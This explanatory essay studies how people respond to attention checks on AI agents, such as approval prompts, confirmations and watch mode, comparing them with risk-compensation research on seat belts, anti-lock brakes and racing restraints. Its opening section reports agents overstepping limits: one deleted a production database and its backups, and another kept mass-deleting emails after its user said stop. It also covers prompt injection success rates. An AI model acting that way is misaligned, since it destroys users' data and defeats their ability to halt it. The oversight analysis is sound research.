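# Risk compensation and gaming when people supervise AI agents through attention checks

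## What attention checks on AI agents are, and how people can respond to them

An attention check is a small, frequent demand meant to show that a person supervising a machine is attentive, or to make them so. For AI agents, the check is usually a request to approve an action before the agent takes it, or a pause that begins when the user looks away. People may take more risk because the check is there, satisfy it without attending, or stop reading it, although designers who rely on such checks assume that a person who meets the demand is also supervising. Vehicle safety researchers have argued about such responses for fifty years, and the spread of AI agents has reopened the argument.

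An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that acts on someone's behalf. An agent asked to order groceries opens the shop's website, fills the basket and pays, while a chatbot only returns text for its reader to act on. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) presented an early example, a model that uses ordinary websites by viewing screenshots of the page and then clicking, typing and scrolling.

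People supervise agents because agents make mistakes and because strangers can mislead them. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the agent, gives figures on both. The company ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected users to set, such as purchases and email management, and counted 13 errors. A user could undo eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and the wrong item in a food order. The second danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email for the agent to follow. Of 31 prompt injection scenarios that had worked against earlier versions, 23% still worked against the final model, down from 62% with no mitigations.

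Those numbers are for a model from early 2025, but agents have caused accidents since. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) describes two. In April 2026, a company founder said that a coding agent had deleted his firm's production database and its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. Two months earlier, an agent belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, began mass-deleting her emails and continued after she told it to stop. Yue was evidently paying attention, but it helped less than it should have because attention is only useful if the supervisor can also stop the agent.

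### What the checks register

An approval prompt is a request that the user allow or refuse one action before the agent carries it out. Coding agents use these prompts heavily. By default, OpenAI's coding agent Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it can read files, edit one folder and run local commands without approval. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, actions that trigger a prompt include network requests that the sandbox blocks, edits to files outside the permitted folders, and visits to a new website. Users can reduce the number of prompts with an allow rule, a standing instruction that a kind of action may run without a prompt, or turn prompts off altogether with a bypass mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes both options in Codex, where the bypass mode is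 called Full Access.

A confirmation is an approval prompt that depends more on what an action would do in the world than on where the agent has permission to work. Operator asked for confirmation before making purchases, sending emails and deleting things. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user asks the agent to delete all emails under a certain label. The agent selects them, says it is about to delete them, and asks whether to proceed.

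Watch mode is a setting that pauses the agent when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page, rather than asking the user about a particular action.

All of these checks rely on something that software can easily record. For a prompt or a confirmation it is a click, and for watch mode it is a page in view and some sign of activity. But the designer wants the user to exercise judgment, by comparing what the agent is about to do with what they asked for and refusing if the two differ. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) divides effective oversight into four components: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and intervention in time. A click gives the user control over one action, and a page in view makes observation possible, but neither supplies knowledge. A user who cannot read a shell command can give it their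 full attention and still approve it without knowing what it will do. Trębacz and colleagues name lack of expertise, alongside fatigue, as a reason why people approve Codex commands without fully understanding the consequences.

### Watch mode and confirmations in Operator

OpenAI reserved watch mode for websites where a mistake could be more serious than usual, with email as its main example. According to the system card, when Operator reaches such a site, say Gmail, the user sees a notice that the site handles sensitive data and that they must monitor it for the work to continue. The notice suggests enlarging the view of Operator's browser and offers two buttons, one to keep the task paused and one to monitor it. If the user then becomes inactive or navigates away, execution stops, and they can resume it when they return to the page. The card does not specify what counts as activity or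 how long a user must go without it to be considered inactive.

OpenAI tested confirmations on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have (its recall). OpenAI also estimated that its safeguards, mainly the confirmations, cut the risk from model mistakes by about 90%.

Recall measures only how often the agent asks for confirmation when it should. A confirmation prevents harm only if the user notices the mistake, and the card has no data on how often users did. For a rough calculation, let *r* be the share of harmful mistakes the agent asks about, and let *c* be the user's catch rate, the share of those mistakes that the user stops. If confirmations were the only safeguard, they would reduce risk by *r* × *c*. With *r* at 0.92, a 90% reduction requires a catch rate of about 98%. A user who catches half of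 the mistakes gets a 46% reduction, and one who approves everything gets none. Other safeguards contributed to OpenAI's estimate, so this calculation is only indicative, but 90% looks like a figure for a very attentive user.

OpenAI kept both checks when it replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Watch mode now came on when the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a signed-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the run. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, which the company considered an underestimate, and in 99.9% or 100% of such cases for critical actions such as payments. OpenAI said it might revisit watch mode as it improved other safeguards and learned from deployment.

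Atlas, the web browser that OpenAI launched in October 2025, also had a watch mode, but it may not have been dependable. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) reports trying it on the code-hosting site GitHub and on an online bank. On both, the agent kept navigating after he switched to another application.

OpenAI has discontinued both products. It pulled Atlas after ten months (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*), and its help page *ChatGPT agent* now refers users to ChatGPT Work. The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work seems to have no watch mode. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, tasks continue after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone, and pause when the agent needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. Watch mode would be hard to fit into such a product, because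 a task that stopped whenever its user left could not run in the background.

Dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI introduced in September 2026, follow the same pattern. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, describes an Activity View where users can watch and redirect the work. In one demonstration, a dot prepares a food order and waits for approval before placing it. The payment system described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) also includes user approval, along with a security check on every purchase. So users of background agents, at least, must still confirm actions such as purchases but no longer have to be present while the agent works, and their supervision depends more on those confirmations.

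### Four responses

Four responses to a check are easy to run together.

Risk compensation is taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity seem safer. For example, a cook who installs a smoke alarm might start leaving a pan on the stove while answering the door. Similarly, a user might give an AI agent their whole inbox instead of just a shopping list because the agent will ask before it sends anything. This user may read every confirmation carefully and still be compensating, because they have delegated more than they otherwise would have.

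Gaming a check means doing what it measures without doing what it is meant to ensure. For example, a child who knows a parent will feel the toothbrush bristles might wet them without brushing. A user can game watch mode by leaving the page open on the screen while reading a book. Supervisors can avoid even that effort with a defeat device, which is an object, program or setting that satisfies or disables the check for them.

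Habituation means responding less to a signal because it recurs often and seldom matters. For example, people who hear car alarms on their street most nights stop going to the window. Unlike gaming, habituation is unintentional, and habituated users may sincerely believe that they are still reading the prompts. Gomes and McPeak argue that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, an article from the company behind the code editor Cursor.

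Justified trust can look like negligence from outside. A manager reads every letter that a new assistant drafts and, after a year without a mistake, reads one in ten. This is reasonable, because attention is scarce and the assistant now needs less of it. It is also reasonable for a user to supervise an agent less, provided the agent really has become more reliable on the tasks in question. Habituation and justified trust can both develop after a long run of uneventful prompts, so the user's confidence is a poor guide to which one explains the reduced checking. A better test is whether the user would start reading again if the agent began to make mistakes or took on a riskier job.

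Suppose four people each receive 100 confirmation requests from the same email agent in a month and approve them all. The first reads every message, but has given the agent access to clients' contracts because the confirmations felt like protection. The second approves without reading to keep the work moving. The third read the messages at first, but by the end of the month noticed only the button. The fourth checked the agent closely for weeks, found it reliable, and now skims. The log shows 100 approvals for each of them. Response times would distinguish only the first person, who takes longer; the other three all answer quickly.

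The approval rate doesn't distinguish careful supervisors from negligent ones, because most requests should be approved. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, in which 720 of 10,000 actions crossed the sandbox boundary. A model reviewed these actions in place of a human and refused 7 of them. If it was about right, a perfect human supervisor would have approved 99% of the requests, and a supervisor who approved everything would have decided only 7 of them differently. At that base rate, a supervisor who approved 97% of requests could be overcautious.

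To tell the responses apart, an investigator needs to know what the user delegated before and after the check was introduced, whether the user stops mistakes that appear on screen, and how often the agent errs. The log does not contain these facts. They matter because a remedy for one response can be wrong for another. Showing fewer prompts may restore a habituated user's attention, but it leaves a compensating user with the same oversized task and fewer chances to catch an error in it. Stricter checks might stop gaming, but they would waste the time of users who have good reason to trust the agent.

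### The comparison with driving

The closest precedent is partial automation in cars, where a system steers and controls speed while the driver must keep watching the road. Willison compared watch mode to a driver-assistance system that requires hands on the wheel. Such systems remind drivers who seem to have stopped supervising, much as Operator paused when its users seemed inattentive. In both settings, the machine handles routine work well enough that its supervisor has little to do for long stretches but must still catch the rare failure.

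The comparison between drivers and users of AI agents is weakest on the stakes. A driver who misses a failure may be injured within seconds. An agent's user may lose only files or money, and may not find out for days. Sometimes the user loses nothing because the harm falls on someone else, such as a client whose private letter went to the wrong address. Drivers have a strong reason to supervise even without reminders, because they want to avoid injury. An agent's user often has no reason as strong, so gaming might well be more common with agents. But risk compensation might be weaker, because it requires people to feel safer than before, and a confirmation box may not make them feel much safer if the danger already seemed remote and abstract. Evidence from cars cannot show which effect is larger.

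Agents also allow checks that wouldn't work in cars. Unlike a car on a motorway, an agent can stop halfway through a task and wait an hour for its user, losing only time. Many of an agent's mistakes are also reversible, as were 8 of the 13 Operator made.

Other differences make the supervisor's job harder. The author of a prompt injection is trying to deceive the agent and may adapt to whatever check is in place. A driver faces no such adversary and supervises only one car. Operator's users could run several tasks at once in separate conversations, and OpenAI's example was ordering a mug on one site while booking a campsite on another. If both sites had been sensitive, the user could have met watch mode's requirements on only one page at a time.

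## The view that safety measures are offset by riskier behaviour

The suspicion that drivers respond to safety improvements by driving faster dates back to at least 1938. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, quotes a paper from that year in which Gibson and Crooks argued that more efficient brakes would not by themselves make driving safer. Better brakes shorten the distance a car needs to stop, but drivers soon learn the new distance and allow only the same relative margin around it, so they drive faster or follow more closely. On this view, they do so because they always valued speed and it is now less dangerous, not because they are careless.

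### The offset model

The economic version of the argument starts from the fact that nobody drives as safely as possible. Someone who wanted only safety would not drive. Drivers accept some danger because they get something in return, usually saved time.

Let *e* be the intensity with which a person drives. Intensity is mostly speed, but Vrolix notes that later writers added other things people might do more of in a safer car, such as driving in bad weather, driving tired or drunk, or letting a teenager take the wheel. Let *B*(*e*) be the benefit of driving at that intensity, *p*(*e*) the chance of an accident, and *L* the loss if one happens. The driver chooses *e* to maximise

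*B*(*e*) − *p*(*e*)*L*

A driver speeds up until the added benefit of going a little faster equals the added expected loss. A seat belt lowers *L*, so extra speed adds less expected loss while its benefit stays the same, and the driver speeds up until the two are equal again. This holds for any driver who notices the belt and who gains less from each increase in speed than from the one before.

How far the driver speeds up depends on the shape of the benefit curve. In the simplest case, *p* = *ke*, every unit of intensity adds the same amount *k* to the chance of an accident. The driver then raises intensity until the benefit of one more unit equals *kL*, and expected harm is *kL* × *e*.

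| Benefit curve | Chosen intensity | Expected harm | Harm after a 20% cut in *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* ln *e* | *b*/(*kL*) | *b* | unchanged |
| 2*b*√*e* | *b*²/(*kL*)² | *b*²/(*kL*) | up 25% |
| *ae* − *e*²/2 | *a* − *kL* | *kL*(*a* − *kL*) | down 12% if *kL* = *a*/3 |

With the logarithmic curve, one more unit of intensity is worth *b*/*e*. Setting that equal to *kL* gives *e* = *b*/(*kL*), so expected harm is *b* for any *L*. If a belt cuts the loss by a fifth, this driver has a quarter more accidents and suffers the same harm on average. With the square-root curve, the value of extra speed falls more slowly, and the driver speeds up so much that harm rises. The third curve peaks at *e* = *a*, the intensity the driver would choose if accidents did no harm. A driver already near that peak gains little from more speed and keeps most of the added safety. Any cut in *L* reduces harm when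 *kL* is below *a*/2, though by less than an engineer would predict, but a small cut increases harm when *kL* is above *a*/2.

For example, if *a* is 15 and *kL* is 5, the driver chooses an intensity of 10 and expected harm is 50. A safety device then cuts the loss per accident by 20%, which lowers *kL* to 4. The driver raises the intensity to 11, and accidents rise by 10%. Expected harm falls to 44, a reduction of 12%, whereas an engineer who assumed unchanged driving would have predicted 20%. The offset is the share of a measure's predicted benefit that is lost to changed behaviour, here 8 of the 20 percentage points, or 40%. If *kL* had started at 10, the same device would have raised expected harm from 50 to 56.

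David Henderson, an economist writing for Econlib, points out that this is an application of the law of demand. When something gets cheaper, people buy more of it, but the law doesn't imply that they spend more in total. Expected harm corresponds to total spending here. The theory therefore implies that drivers will offset some of the safety gain by taking more risk, but only evidence can show how much. The claim that safety measures defeat themselves is a claim about the shape of *B*.

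Henderson also describes making the trade in reverse, by driving more carefully when a passenger was less protected. He was driving at 65 to 70 miles an hour when his young daughter asked to undo her seat belt and fetch a book from the back. He agreed, slowed to 55 and watched the road more closely until she had it. In a more extreme thought experiment, which economists usually credit to Gordon Tullock, every steering wheel has a sharp spike mounted in the middle to make people drive safely. Few people doubt that this would work, and defenders of the offset view ask why the effect should vanish when the change is smaller and reduces the danger instead.

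Even a driver who cancels out the belt's safety gain by driving faster is better off with it, because they could have kept to their old speed and chose not to. Henderson told Peltzman at the time that being able to drive more intensely is itself a benefit. Pedestrians don't get this benefit, and the belt doesn't protect them in a collision, so their loss per accident is unchanged while accidents become more frequent. In the numerical example, a pedestrian's expected harm rises by 10%.

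The model also applies to AI agents if *e* stands for how much a user delegates, including how many tasks, which accounts and how large a payment. An approval prompt lowers the loss the user expects from a mistake, because they expect to catch some mistakes in time. But people respond to the protection they believe they have, even though the harm depends on their actual protection. Suppose the user in the example believes that a prompt cuts the expected loss by 20% and delegates 11 units instead of 10. If they then approve everything without reading, *kL* is still 5 and expected harm is 55, more than the 50 they faced without the prompt. Vrolix describes a similar idea from the psychologist Klebelsberg, who argued that traffic becomes less safe when drivers' feeling of safety grows by more than their actual safety.

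### Peltzman's study and the dispute over its data

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, tested the argument in 1975 on American car safety rules. Economists now call risk compensation in response to such rules the Peltzman effect. In the mid to late 1960s, the federal government had required seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would be 20% higher without these devices.

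Peltzman used American accident data from 1947 to 1972. He estimated how the death rate varied with economic and other variables, used this to work out what the rate would have been without the safety rules, and compared the result with the actual rate. He also made comparisons between places. The result he put forward most confidently was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", a sentence quoted at the start of the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), a chapter in *The Essential UCLA School of Economics*. The rules seemed to have saved some occupants' lives, but more pedestrians died and there were more accidents that only damaged property.

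The shift in deaths from people inside cars to people outside them is better evidence for the theory than the flat total. The model predicts this shift. Total deaths might have stayed level because the devices did not work, but useless devices would not have caused the shift.

Still, Peltzman inferred the change in behaviour from death and accident statistics rather than by observing drivers. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), a version of the study that he wrote for a think tank, has a milder conclusion: the evidence was broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking by drivers.

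Peltzman's result depended on his estimate of what would have happened without the rules, and critics challenged that estimate. In Joksch and Peltzman's *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976), which includes a reply from Peltzman, H. C. Joksch argued that Peltzman had chosen some of his variables arbitrarily, that some were correlated with each other, and that he had left out important factors. When Joksch reconstructed the equations, they were too unstable to use for prediction. Comparisons between places and comparisons over time also gave conflicting results about important factors, and Peltzman's conclusions about young drivers did not match the accidents they actually had.

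Leon Robertson went further and disputed that drivers had taken more risks. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), he objected that Peltzman had combined deaths that should have been separated, chiefly those of motorcyclists with those of pedestrians and cyclists. If more people take up motorcycling, more motorcyclists will die, and the combined total will rise even if every car driver behaves exactly as before. When Robertson adjusted the model for the types of vehicle involved and dropped the proxy measures that he thought distorted it, the results supported the opposite conclusion: regulation had substantially reduced deaths among car occupants, pedestrian deaths had not changed, and there was no sign of riskier driving in the regulated cars.

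Peltzman also replied to Robertson, who responded with *Rejoinder to Peltzman* (1977). Peltzman no longer defends the study's statistics. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls the study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He stands by the theory, and says his critics dispute only the size of the response in particular cases. That is true of many of them, including Crandall and Graham, who estimated in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) that the offset was much smaller than the engineering benefit, but Robertson concluded that the evidence did not support Peltzman's theory of driver behaviour at all.

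Peltzman also denies that he is against seat belts. He says he has never told anyone not to wear one, and that people who think otherwise have misunderstood his aim. His point was that a rule stops people from doing something they want to do without removing their reason for wanting it, so they will look for another way to get it. This is consistent with the model, in which the belt benefits the wearer whatever the size of the offset.

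The 1975 study is therefore weak support for the view that riskier behaviour almost completely offsets safety measures. Peltzman and Robertson could reach opposite conclusions about the same roads because there were several plausible ways to model a long series of national totals. Robertson's corrections also removed the shift towards pedestrians, which was the most telling part of the study's result.

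### Wilde's target level of risk

Peltzman left the size of the offset open, but the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a theory that predicts it, called risk homeostasis. In this theory, each person has a target level of risk that they are willing to accept. They keep comparing the risk they perceive with this target and change their behaviour to close any gap. A driver who gets a safer car perceives less risk than they are willing to accept, so they drive less cautiously until the perceived risk returns to the target.

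In Wilde's theory, compensation is therefore practically complete. Safety can improve or worsen while people adjust, but in the long run a country's accident rate depends on how many accidents its population will tolerate, whatever equipment the government requires. Everyone behaves like the model's driver with the logarithmic curve, but Wilde's explanation is that people return to a set level of risk, rather than that they trade speed against danger.

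Wilde thought accidents could be reduced by lowering the level of risk people aim for. He proposed four ways to do this: reward safe behaviour, reward drivers who have not crashed, punish unsafe behaviour, and punish drivers who have crashed. By the same reasoning, an approval prompt on an AI agent would have no lasting benefit unless it changed how much risk users wanted to take. Penalising users for the mistakes they approve might do so.

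Supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries per head immediately fell sharply. According to Wilde, drivers took great care because they perceived more danger than usual, then relaxed as the new arrangement became familiar, and accident rates returned to their previous level within a year. The episode suggests that fear makes people careful for a time, but it is poor evidence that people cancel out lasting safety improvements, because the danger drivers perceived was temporary.

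Wilde does not explain in detail how people set their targets or how a researcher could measure one, which makes the theory hard to refute. If accidents fall permanently after a new rule, a supporter can always say that the rule lowered the target.

One supporter did make a testable prediction. Pfafferott recounts in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design* how Adams, a leading advocate of Wilde's theory, took his opposition to compulsory seat belts as far as the House of Commons. Adams expected belted drivers to endanger pedestrians and cyclists so much that the extra victims would soon cancel out the lives saved in cars. Parliament insisted on scientific studies to accompany the law, and the results two years later showed that what Adams feared had not happened.

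### Munich taxis and NASCAR drivers

Pfafferott, who worked at Germany's federal road research institute, was sympathetic to the idea of risk compensation. He reports a survey that ranked 70 types of car by their share of accidents in North Rhine-Westphalia, adjusted for mileage. High-performance cars with good safety equipment were near the top, and many slower and more basic cars were near the bottom. This is weak evidence that safety equipment leads to riskier driving, because people who like driving fast buy fast cars. A better test would use drivers who do not choose their own equipment.

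In the Munich taxi study, Aschenbrenner, Biehl and Wurm randomly assigned a sample of taxi drivers to cars with and without anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking under hard braking so that the driver can still steer. Because assignment was random, drivers who liked speed should have been about equally common in both groups. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

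Pfafferott reported that drivers with anti-lock brakes had somewhat more accidents than drivers without them, at the same mileage and under similar conditions. In his book *Target Risk*, Wilde puts the total at 747 accidents and says the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The safer reading is therefore that the brakes made no difference to the number of accidents, which is also what complete offset predicts. Anti-lock brakes reduce the chance of an accident at a given intensity, so they lower *k* and not *L*, and a driver with the logarithmic benefit curve would drive more intensely until accidents were as frequent as before.

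The researchers also identified six ways the drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the brakes could do in some conditions. Those two are easy to imagine in someone supervising an AI agent.

Some of the missing benefit, however, may have been unrelated to the taxi drivers' behaviour. A car that stops in a shorter distance is easier for the car behind to hit. In crash data from five American states, anti-lock brakes reduced the risk of running into the car in front on wet roads by about 32% and increased the risk of being struck from behind by about 30%. A fleet's total number of accidents could therefore stay the same even if no driver changed their behaviour, and that total alone would look like evidence of complete compensation.

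An American experiment did not find the change in driving expected from the Munich result. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, published a study in which researchers lent six instrumented cars to drivers for two months each, one month with anti-lock brakes and one without. The type of brake had no significant effect on any measure of driving they examined. The experiment was small, and a month may be too short for ordinary drivers to learn what the new brakes can do, whereas taxi drivers get more practice because they drive all day. Even so, the result makes it less likely that the Munich finding applies generally.

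Stock-car racing offers a cleaner test in one respect, because the safety device itself does not affect whether cars crash. In 2001 NASCAR, which runs the main American stock-car series, made drivers wear a head-and-neck restraint called the HANS device. In a crash, the seat belts hold the driver's body while the head keeps moving, which can fracture the base of the skull. The device makes the head and body move together. It lowers *L* without changing *k*, so if drivers did not respond to it, the number of accidents should have stayed the same.

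In *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, Pope and Tollison (2010) used race-level data to study NASCAR's head and neck restraint mandate as a natural experiment. They found that the restraint almost completely eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but accidents per race increased and spectators and pit crews were at greater risk. Racing also avoids some of the usual complications of road data, because organisers postpone races when it rains, nobody on the track is drunk, and all the drivers are professionals who know the danger well.

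The main weakness is that other changes followed the mandate. NASCAR's *A legacy of safety* describes large changes to the track, the car and the driver's restraints over the next two decades, and tracks began replacing their concrete walls with energy-absorbing ones in 2002, a year after the mandate. Softer walls also lower *L*, so if they made drivers bolder, that would still be risk compensation, though not for the restraint. Changes to the cars are a bigger problem because they could have caused more crashes without making anyone feel safer.

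Taken at face value, the NASCAR result supports a weaker claim than its admirers sometimes draw from it. Racing drivers have about as strong a reason as anyone to convert safety into speed, since driving faster helps them win, yet the restraint did protect them. The offset was far from complete for drivers wearing the restraint, and the extra danger fell on people who were not wearing it. If users of AI agents compensate in the same way, the harm might fall mostly on their clients and correspondents, and it would not show up in a study that counted only the users' own losses.

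### Safety measures that postpone failure

A related argument about AI reaches a more drastic conclusion without assuming that feeling safer changes anyone's behaviour. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) ask the reader to imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and get her higher but would not prevent the fall. If she falls now she will break a few bones, but if she falls from higher up she may die, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

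Their argument about AI has four premises. First, a safety failure, which might be defined as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, will certainly occur. Second, the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be. Third, safety measures raise the level of power we should expect at the first failure, because they keep the system running for longer while it improves. Fourth, if we expect an action to make things worse, we should not take it. It follows that we should not take the safety measures. The argument does not apply to safety measures in general, because sterilising surgical instruments does not help them become more dangerous, and locking a door does not help burglars become more powerful.

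The argument depends heavily on its first premise, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that the damage from a failure doubles each year, from 2 units in the first year to 8 in the third, and that a safety measure delays the first failure from the first year to the third. If failure is certain, the measure adds 6 units of damage. If the measure also has a greater than 75% chance of preventing failure permanently, it reduces expected damage.

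Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can ever be that good. Every safeguard depends on fallible people, rules and hardware, which limits how reliable it can realistically be. Near-perfect safety also requires increasingly fine control, whereas damage can be done without any. Even if AI helps with safety, so that the power to protect grows along with the power to harm, the balance between them will still fluctuate, and a brief shift towards harm does more damage the later it comes. These are good reasons to distrust a promise of perfect safety, but weaker reasons to be certain that a catastrophe will happen.

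Ranking actions by the damage done in the first failure, as the argument does, can also be misleading. In the paper's own example, a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it is obviously right, even though it makes the first successful attack much larger. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but reply that the future of AI is less certain than the example, and that an early failure might make later ones less likely. They answer the suggestion that people learn from failures by saying that if safety makes one climb end worse, it makes every climb end worse.

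That last answer seems to rely on a feature of climbing that AI lacks. A climber who falls has to start again from the ground, but AI does not lose its power after an accident. If the calculation above assumes a failure every year without the measure, preventing the first two reduces total damage from 14 units to 8. The argument works only if an early failure would stop or slow the development of more dangerous systems. The climbing analogy cannot show whether it would, because that depends on politics and industry.

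In Peltzman's model, people respond to a safety measure by using the same technology more intensely, whereas the climbing argument can hold even if people behave exactly as before, because the technology itself becomes more powerful. For example, an approval prompt might catch an agent's small mistakes for years while the developer keeps extending the agent's powers. The first serious mistake to get through would then come when the agent could do the most damage. An experiment showing that users delegate no more when prompts are switched on would be evidence against risk compensation, but not against the climbing argument.

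The climbing argument involves behaviour at one point, where Cappelen and colleagues suggest that if AI seems safe it will attract more funding, which will speed up progress and bring the catastrophe forward. This is risk compensation by investors, and as with drivers, the claim needs evidence about how much people change their behaviour.

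## The view that offsetting is partial and depends on conditions

Many researchers who returned to Peltzman's question agreed with him that people who feel safer may take more risk. But they found that this cancels only part of a safety measure's benefit, and that the response varies in size between measures. On this view, Peltzman was wrong to treat a real tendency as if it were strong everywhere.

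### New estimates from road deaths

Two studies from the mid-1980s reworked Peltzman's analysis. Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, showed that reasonable changes to his model altered its result considerably. Their own analysis suggested that safety standards saved tens of thousands of American lives during the 1970s. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model with richer data and found little or no offset.

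Crandall and Graham extended the data to 1981 and added factors that Peltzman had left out, including the average weight of cars and the share of miles driven on rural roads. They estimated deaths inside cars separately from deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, which should rise if people drive less carefully. The estimates showed some increase in pedestrian and cyclist deaths, but it was far too small to cancel out the fall in deaths inside cars.

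Britain's seat belt law, which took effect in January 1983, produced a similar pattern. Vrolix summarises Harvey and Durbin's study for Parliament, which used monthly figures from 1969 to 1984. Casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, but pedestrian deaths rose by 7.8% and cyclist deaths by 13.4%. Harvey and Durbin did not rule out risk compensation or other causes. Adams was wrong about the total, but he may have been partly right that harm would shift to pedestrians and cyclists.

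### Watching drivers before and after seat belt laws

Death rates are only indirect evidence of how people drive, so some researchers measured the driving itself. In *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, Lund and Zador (1984) studied drivers in Newfoundland before and after a law that raised belt use from 16% to 77%, and compared them with drivers in Nova Scotia, where neither the law nor belt use changed. They measured speed, following distance, turns in front of other traffic and responses to yellow lights. Relative to the Nova Scotians, the only change among Newfoundland drivers was that they drove more slowly on four-lane expressways. About three in five of them had just started wearing a belt, so a strong response to belts should have been visible in the averages.

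The same researchers and two colleagues got more mixed results in England. Eight or nine months after the seat belt law took effect, drivers drove through sharp curves more slowly than they had a year earlier. Women drove faster on straight two-lane roads, but men did not. Following distances and speeds on four-lane roads did not change. One increase and one decrease among several measures could easily be due to chance.

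Experiments in which researchers told people when to wear a belt give the offset view more support. Vrolix describes one by Streff and Geller in which people drove a go-kart without a belt, then drove faster after putting one on. Janssen found a similar effect on a Dutch motorway among drivers who normally went unbelted but had to wear a belt for the trial. In a follow-up, new wearers also tended to drive closer to the car in front. So some people do take more risk when belted, at least when an experimenter has just drawn their attention to the belt. The Newfoundland results suggest that this response is too weak or too rare to change traffic as a whole.

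### Comparing American states

American states began to require seat belts at different times from the mid-1980s, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet. Vrolix reports that Evans and Graham made this comparison in 1991, using data from 50 states for 1975 to 1987. The laws reduced deaths among car occupants by about 8%, roughly what engineers had predicted. But in states with secondary enforcement, where police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping them for something else, deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians, 14.3% among cyclists and 3.4% among motorcyclists.

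Those percentages make the offset look larger than it is, because far more people die inside cars than outside them. In the 1980s and 1990s, the United States had roughly 35,000 occupant deaths and 5,000 other traffic deaths a year, according to Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003). An 8% fall in occupant deaths would save 2,800 lives a year, and a 9% rise in deaths outside cars would offset about a sixth of that gain, or 450 lives.

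Cohen and Einav doubted that even this much was due to riskier driving. They had data on how many people in each state actually wore belts between 1983 and 1997. Drivers are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous, so a simple comparison makes belts look harmful, and Cohen and Einav reproduced this misleading result. They then compared each state with itself over time and used the belt laws to isolate changes in belt use that did not simply reflect drivers' own sense of danger. With this method, they found that belts clearly reduced deaths inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them. The link between danger and belt use probably also explains why Garbacz, who had found little offset in 1985, reported signs of it in some later work.

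In Cohen and Einav's linear model, the best estimate is that about 13 more people die outside cars for every 100 lives that belts save inside them. This estimate is not statistically significant, and its margin of error runs from 13 fewer deaths to about 40 more if the number of lives saved is treated as exact. The result therefore does not rule out a sizeable offset, but it is hard to reconcile with Wilde's claim that compensation is practically complete.

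Cohen and Einav also estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal government's figure was 5,536. They attribute the difference to the government's method, which relied on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes. The drivers who resist belts longest may also be the most reckless, in which case the first people to comply with a law are those who need it least. A safety measure can therefore save fewer lives than predicted, which can look like an offset, even if nobody drives worse.

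In one version of the analysis, deaths outside cars rose by about 8% in states that let police stop drivers just for being unbelted (primary enforcement). This rise was left unexplained, and it disappeared in the linear version. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) replicated the study and extended it to 2019, by which time another 21 states had moved from secondary to primary enforcement. Primary laws reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%, and the main models again showed no effect on deaths outside cars. But when Anderson and colleagues gave populous states more weight, three of four models showed more deaths outside cars after states tightened enforcement, so a small offset in the larger states is still possible.

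Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most tests had found offsetting behaviour, though those tests used aggregate data rather than data on individual drivers. A critical review from 2000 called the evidence for significant offsetting weak. Both can be true, because many studies that detect an offset find only a small one.

### Helmets and masks

Bicycle helmets should be easier to study, because an experimenter can hand one to a cyclist. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three had mixed results and two supported it. In ten of them, helmet wearers behaved more safely than other cyclists, and several of these found that helmet wearers were less likely to have been drinking.

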